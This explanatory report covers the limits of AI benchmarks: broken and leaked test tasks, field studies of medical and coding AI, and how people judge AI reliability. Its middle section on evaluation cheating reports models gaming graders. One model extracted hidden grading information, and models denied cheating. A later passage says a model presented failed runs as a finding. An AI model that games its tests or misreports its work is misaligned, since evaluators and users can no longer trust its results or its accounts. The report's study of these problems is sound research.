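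The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the checks were too strict. One check required a function name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks covered things that weren't in the task description. One task described a single bug, but its checks also tested the fixes for two others.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a model could score at most 83.6% without cheating, not far above the best models' scores at the time. These faults made models look worse than they were. Because the audit left out every task o3 solved reliably, it was less likely to find tasks with checks lax enough to pass a wrong fix.

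Leaks also let models pass tasks with unfair checks, because an overly strict check rejects a good original solution but accepts a remembered one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions. A higher score could therefore mean only that a model had seen more of the answers.

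OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some checks were again too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

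By these counts, 66 to 73% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7 percentage points of a model's 80.3% score must have come from broken tasks. The model may have guessed or memorized the unstated requirements, or passed because the checks were lax. Faults in a test can therefore raise or lower a score, and the share of broken tasks doesn't show which effect is larger.

### When a model exploits the test

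A model that can run code and browse the web may find a way to pass a task without doing it. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, call this evaluation cheating. By their definition, a model cheats when it "exploits a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how the evaluator built it, so the result is not a valid measurement. They distinguish finding the answer during the test from gaming the grader, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing what the task was meant to require.

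By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or meaning to deceive anyone. NIST explains that a measurement goes wrong whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the intended task scores lower than one that takes a shortcut.

Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search the records of past tests for cheating. They found that each kind of cheating had let models pass in 0.1 to 0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks. On an internal security test, the figure was 4.8%. The true rates may be higher, since the search may have missed cases. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tested for cheating by setting tasks that have no honest solution. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Asking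 models whether they cheated is less dependable. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested had tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026).

In June 2026, cheating made it impossible for METR to give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases the model extracted hidden information about how the evaluators would check its answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three scoring rules:

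| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured 50% horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats successfully on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 in 10 and its horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 3 in 6 and the horizon equals the length of these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10 and the horizon is longer than these tasks.

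METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This measures how often the model does the task as intended, which is what someone who wants to give it work needs to know. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut hadn't been there.

Discarding attempts that involved cheating is meant to estimate how the model would do if it never cheated. The estimate is sound only if the model would have solved the discarded tasks as often as similar tasks it attempted without cheating. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the estimate will be too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

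If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model passes by any means. Someone worried about a system that ignores restrictions might want to know this, but finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from completing a week of software work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

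Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give a better estimate. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of tasks affects how often models cheat.

### Keeping tests private, replacing them and auditing them

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Leaks through public copies | Outsiders can't check the questions or the scores |
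| Regularly replaced questions | Training on questions before the test | Constant writing, and scores from different editions are hard to compare |
| Published audits | Faulty answers and cheating that go unnoticed | Many hours of expert work, and the details may give away answers |

Private test questions can still leak, because evaluators usually have to send them to a company's servers to test its model, and trust the company not to train on them. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a poor test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test without disclosing what the test contained or how other companies' models did on it.

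New questions work best when they are more recent than the model's training data. Chen and colleagues warn that sets of recent programming tasks are small and cover only some kinds of problem. Programs can write new questions with less effort. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and two other models guess missing parts of questions. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less memorisation. But automatic variation can change how hard a question is, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's questions.

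New questions can also lose their value soon after they come into use. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and grade by what the finished program does. Another team changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. When *Benchleaking* repeated the comparison between original and changed tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have become fitted to the original tasks, or the changed tasks may be harder.

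Audits address wrong answer keys, which neither secrecy nor new questions will correct. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish what reviewers checked, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what was done about leaks, and a second score on the tasks that passed review. OpenAI's audits fell short of this because the company did not publish its verdict on each task, so other developers can't recalculate their scores on the sound tasks.

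Zhang and colleagues kept the GSM1k problems private but promised to release them by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Publication lets outsiders check the earlier results but makes the problems much less useful for testing later models.

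## How systems that score well perform in actual use

A test with a correct answer key and no leaked questions can be a poor guide to how well a system will perform in actual use. The makers of a test choose clean inputs, supply all the information a task needs, leave out the people who would use the system, and often accept work that a paying client would send back. Users also need a system to be right nearly every time, and an average score doesn't show whether it is. Most of the disappointing results below have one or more of these causes.

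### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the retina, which doctors can detect early in a photograph of the back of the eye. Google built a program to grade these photographs. On existing collections, it detected the disease about as well as specialists, with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then studied the program at 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). Nurses there had been sending photographs to a specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for a reply, while the program could answer within minutes.

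The retinal screening system rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Its designers had made it reject unclear pictures to avoid wrong results, but many clinics had no room they could darken enough to take a good picture. Nurses were annoyed when it rejected pictures that looked healthy to them. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Clinics also had to upload each picture over a slow internet connection, and one clinic screened only half as many patients as usual when its connection failed for two hours.

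An accuracy figure that covers only the graded pictures leaves out the ones the program rejects. A program that grades 79% of pictures and is right about 95% of those gives a correct result for only 75% of all the pictures. The clinics' photographs differed from the test photographs, as ObjectNet's pictures of chairs on their sides differed from ImageNet's. But Google's program rejected many of the clinics' photographs as unsuitable, so the result was mostly extra trips rather than wrong diagnoses.

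The same technology later did well in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients and found that the program was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists. The program could therefore work outside the laboratory, but the early trouble shows that its published accuracy was not enough to predict what would happen in a particular clinic.

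### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence that an image-reading system can help in ordinary care comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or cases get the system. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. About 106,000 Swedish women had a routine mammogram. For half, two radiologists read the X-rays, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, software first rated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

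Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group had no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, the AI group needed 44% fewer X-ray readings. Cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, which are often aggressive, were 12% less common in the AI group. This difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

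The two percentages depend on how the trial counted cancers. It divided the number found at screening by that number plus the cancers diagnosed before the next screening:

AI group: 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%

Other group: 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women were diagnosed between screenings. If all 76 cancers had been about to cause symptoms, diagnoses between screenings should have fallen by about 76. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer two years early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment, and the trial's figures don't separate these cases.

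Conditions in Sweden were easier for the software than those in the first Thai clinics. Trained staff took the X-rays with standard equipment in an established screening programme, so the images resembled those the software was made for. The software also had a more limited role. It determined how many radiologists would look at each X-ray and suggested where they might look first, but the radiologists decided which women to call back. In Thailand, a patient could be sent to another clinic just because the program did not grade a picture. The Swedish researchers also compared the whole procedure, including the radiologists' work, with existing hospital practice, which can't be done with labelled images alone.

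### Medical advice from a chatbot

Radiologists know what to do with a marked X-ray, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide what to tell it and which parts of its answer to trust. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people do this.

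In one study, 1,298 people in Britain received short medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned either to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. On their own, the models chose the right course of action less often, in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

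Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out relevant information. When tested alone, the models had received the full scenario at once, like the complete instructions in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. The rest occurred afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but people named one in their final answer only about half as often. The models typically offered several possibilities, and people often picked the wrong ones.

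Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict well how people would do. This is a reason for caution about any test of conversation that uses simulated users, including Laban and Hayashi's.

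The participants were acting out someone else's illness. A person in real pain might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models have also replaced all three models in the trial. A better model could address both failures the researchers found by asking about the missing details and recommending one clear course of action. But a higher score on medical exam questions would not show that it does this, since the old models could already answer them correctly.

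### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programming should be a favourable case for AI, because developers know how to describe a problem and can run the code they get back. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR tested this with 16 developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

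The models in the trial already did well on programming tests, and two of the differences described above help explain the result. First, experienced maintainers know things about a project that nobody has written down, which is also part of why they were so much faster than METR's contractors on the same repairs. Second, maintainers are stricter than an automatic check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a later finding that maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench.

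A simple calculation shows how this can make a useful tool cost time. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, AI produces acceptable work with probability p, and the developer spends c minutes on writing the request, waiting and checking. If the AI's work is no good, the developer does the task by hand. The average time is

c + (1 − p)h,

which is less than h only if c is less than p × h. In METR's trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. At that rate, AI would save time on a one-hour task only if asking, waiting and checking took less than about 26 minutes. At a success rate of 90%, they could take up to 54.

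METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the new results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include no change. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50% of those in the trial told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours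 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing to take part. Some developers never finished tasks they had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to report how long a task had taken.

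METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time than it estimated. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), tries to work out how much more. Across the published data, AI cut the time tasks took by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The most successful developer saved about 25%. If half of the relevant work was missing from the data, and that half resembled the most favourable cases in it, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and doesn't offer this figure as a best guess. But 20% isn't an upper limit either, because the data may include nothing like a task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI.

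METR's *Progress Report* says the second trial suggests that recent models speed developers up materially, which is more than the intervals alone support. METR also relied on developers' own reports, and the first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts. Developers' refusal to work without AI is better evidence, because they gave up money. Even so, people may prefer a tool because it makes the work more pleasant. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

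Tools have improved a great deal since then, and researchers now debate larger gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, even though coding is only part of their job. Others at METR disagree. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, eight times as many lines could represent much less than eight times as much work.

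### Freelance projects

Researchers can test whether AI can do a whole job, rather than how much it helps a person. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay on the website Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

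When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 240. The failures were often basic. Reviewers found amateur-quality work in 45.6% of the failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%. Some agents delivered videos that stopped early, or drew a house whose shape changed between views.

By February 2026 the best score had reached only 4.2%. It then rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise.

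Changes in the test conditions may explain some of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and better software but still scored below 4%, so those changes alone made little difference. By the time Fable 5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project and other models $50, because Fable 5 cost more to run. The later scores are more useful to someone hiring an AI agent, who would want it to have good tools, but not all of the increase came from better models.

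An attractive result can also hide a failure. One client wanted a plan of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the index was poor at such checks. It had been tuned to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

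Scale Labs reports that its human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but evaluators can agree this often without much skill when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on 94% of all projects. Now that about 41% of the best model's work passes, the scores depend much more on how consistently people judge work that is close to acceptable.

Other tests of valuable work gave very different pictures of the same generation of models. Brand and Burnham compared three of them in February 2026:

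| Test | Work | Average human time | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research and writing tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 4% |

Someone who saw only the GDPval results might have thought that AI could already do most office work, while someone who saw only the Remote Labor Index might have thought it could do almost none. Scores depended more on the type of work than on its length. Models scored lowest on the longest tasks, but they did better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. Within the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating a time horizon. Current models can finish in minutes some digital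 art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

The scoring also differs. GDPval's 74% counts ties, where experts rated the AI's work and the person's as equal, and these made up 14% of all tasks. In APEX-Agents, an AI judge scores the work against a list of facts. The benchmark's makers also revised its tasks to be hard for models, which may have made them less typical of the profession.

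All three tests give the AI one set of instructions and grade one delivery. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and ask for revisions. APEX-Agents hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones, but none of the tests requires an agent to know a company's strategy or its unwritten policies. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that people work differently, delegating and checking more, rather than that whole jobs are automated. The Remote Labor Index is the closest to real work in this respect, because freelancers usually get a brief and some files too, but it excludes all projects that involved talking with the client.

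### Grading AI like an employee

Epoch AI, which maintains the index of general capability, has tried to supply the missing context by testing models on its own work. In a first attempt, the models failed all of one researcher's tasks. Epoch AI then assembled a larger set of tasks, including planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

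*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of those standards on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding.

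Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work, despite the grade of 65%. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 82% per requirement it would succeed 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a model can improve for a long time without doing any task well enough, and then become useful quite suddenly.

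In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make them poor judges of when to ask for help.

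The result of "none" comes partly from how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the collection will always consist of work that models can't yet do, however much of Epoch's work they take over. The result is good evidence that important parts of Epoch's work still need people, but it doesn't show what share of the work that is, and one small research group is not typical of employers.

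Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar, who run organisations that test AI, think the usual problem with AI products is unreliable performance, not poor performance. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, they give the example of Devin, a coding agent that had impressive demonstrations and test scores but sometimes failed unexpectedly when people tried it on their own work. Their diagnosis fits the two users who got opposite advice about a brain bleed. It fits the early freelance results less well, since most of those agents were not good enough. The distinction matters because a buyer can use an unreliable system if its mistakes are easy to catch, but checking won't help much with a system that almost never produces acceptable work.

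### Work that benchmarks leave out

These studies cover a small part of what people do for a living. GDPval is one of the broadest tests of work, but its 44 occupations are about 4% of the 1,016 on the United States government's list. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 tests of AI agents with that list and found that the tests concentrate on programming, while most employment and wages are in other kinds of work.

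*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general activities that the government uses to describe jobs, such as analysing data or repairing equipment. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, had no benchmark. Controlling machines had one, and developing objectives and strategies had two, one of which was a bar exam.

Even these counts overstate coverage. The category "assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, but 13 are versions of two collections of exam questions, MMLU and MMMU. Another is a translation contest, and another tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Two versions of HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, are more relevant, but none of the 21 benchmarks tests the work a nurse does when helping a patient out of bed.

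## How people form expectations of AI

Benchmarks leave out most of what people do at work, and few people look at the scores. Someone wondering whether a chatbot can explain a rash or check a contract usually judges by how it handled other requests, how convincing its answers sound, or what companies and the press have said about it.

### Generalising from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to estimate the chance that it will get another right. They call this the human generalisation function.

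Survey participants read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU (a collection of exams) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult puzzles). The survey did not name any model.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, on the earlier responses to predict which pairs would change people's expectations, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

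Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. On random pairs, BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people would probably change their minds about whether a model could answer a hard chemistry question if it got a simple question about colour wrong, but probably not if it got the colour right.

It is sensible to expect a person who can do a hard task to manage easier ones, since anyone who can do hard chemistry can also name colours. This assumption works less well for models. Llama 2 correctly answered a question about household income and spending, but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It also correctly identified what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games for skipping school.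 In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right. Because of this mismatch, a single capability scale can't describe both people and models.

A more capable model can give worse results if users overestimate it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who finds that the first model can do only arithmetic uses it for nothing else and always gets right answers. The same user sees that the second model can do multivariable calculus and concludes that it is good at mathematics in general. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of the answers will be wrong.

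To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues took eight of them and used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer. They scored each expectation with the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the person's estimate of the chance of a right answer, and y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number α sets how much it matters to doubt a wrong answer compared with trusting a right one. With α = 1, the formula suits someone who uses a model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. With α = 99, it suits someone who needs 99%. After rescaling so that the highest possible score was 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at α = 1 (0.569) and the worst at α = 99 (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly.

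The reversal could be due to chance, because the difference between the scores is small and the researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions. At α = 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The much weaker Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, which implies an estimate only one or two percentage points lower.

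More worryingly, people could hardly tell when GPT-4 would fail. If it answered 70 to 90% of the questions correctly, its two scores imply that people's estimates averaged roughly 60 to 65% both for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. Real users see more than one answer, which should help. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's judgement to change as they learn more about the models.

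People can also underestimate a model. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants tended to overrate AI agents and to see them as a single general intelligence, even when they had evidence against this. But when the agents showed weaknesses early on, participants later underrated them. Users also tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do a kind of task, without considering that it might succeed only some of the time, for example six times in ten.

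### Fluent answers and confident wording

People also judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read a model's answers to questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most answers came with an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

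Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. If people give a group of answers an 80% chance of being right and only 55% are right, their estimates are off by 25 points. The calibration error is the average of these differences over groups of answers with similar estimates. This error was much larger for people than for the models, and the researchers call the difference the calibration gap. On the exam questions, people's errors came mainly from trusting the models too much.

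Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. Participants who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have overestimated the models' scores even if their general impression of the models was accurate.

People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions doesn't explain why. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o mini. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

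In a second experiment, the researchers began some explanations with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose with the model's stated confidence. People also trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (34 words), and they trusted answers with no explanation least. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Chatbot Arena's voters also preferred longer answers, so developers who train models to win votes may also be training them to sound more reliable than they are.

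Wording that matches a model's actual confidence would help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's own probability. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and people were better at spotting wrong answers. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. Outside an experiment, a user who knows which answers are doubtful can look them up.

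A general awareness that AI makes mistakes is less useful. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance on checking the results. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63 and 70% of people said they at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from language models about health, law, elections and other subjects. These findings are compatible, since a source can be right most of the time and still make mistakes. They can't show whether people trust AI too much, because "sometimes" and "somewhat" don't specify an error rate.

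### What people hear about AI

Many people have formed a view of AI without using a chatbot. Only about a third of American adults had used one by August 2024, according to figures in the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). That share has probably grown a great deal since.

People learn about AI partly from news and entertainment. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of three decades of New York Times articles, which found that coverage of AI was more often positive than negative. A later study found that newspaper headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's release. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes research at the University of Texas at Austin on people who think films and television portray AI realistically.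 They were more likely to imagine AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that films caused these beliefs.

Publicity affects which uses of AI people have heard of. In a British survey of 3,513 adults, 61% had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who gets welfare benefits.

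### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert in any topic. People with doctorates can nearly always do what high school students can, so listeners would expect GPT-5 to get easy things right, which is the kind of generalisation that Vafa and colleagues studied.

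OpenAI supported its claims with demonstrations and test scores. VentureBeat reported that the company showed journalists GPT-5 writing the code for a working web application. A demonstration proves that a model can do something at least once, but the company chooses the example, and viewers don't learn how often the model would fail on other tasks. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gave scores of 94.6% on the mathematics competition AIME, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 84.2% on MMMU.

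Some of the claims depended on how OpenAI ran the test. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, GPT-5 gave confident answers about the missing images only 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the earlier model o3. The Mirage study later used different questions and found that a group of models including GPT-5 described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Someone who read only the announcement could have thought OpenAI had almost solved the problem.

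Most users also didn't get the system that had produced the published scores. GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI had run its tests with high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. Free users who reached their limit got a smaller model. On the first day the router also failed for several hours, and Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The experiments suggest that early failures lead people to underrate a system, so this one may have led users to underrate GPT-5.

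Many of the complaints about GPT-5 had little to do with its ability. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that users found it colder than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT without warning. One user wrote that they had lost their only friend overnight. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, mentions a petition for its return that had more than 4,000 signatures. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so fewer than one in 100,000 had signed, which makes the petition weak evidence of what most users thought.

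Critics doubted that GPT-5 was much of an advance. Newport judged it slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and quoted the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that journalists were starting to treat a disappointing launch as proof that AI progress had stalled.

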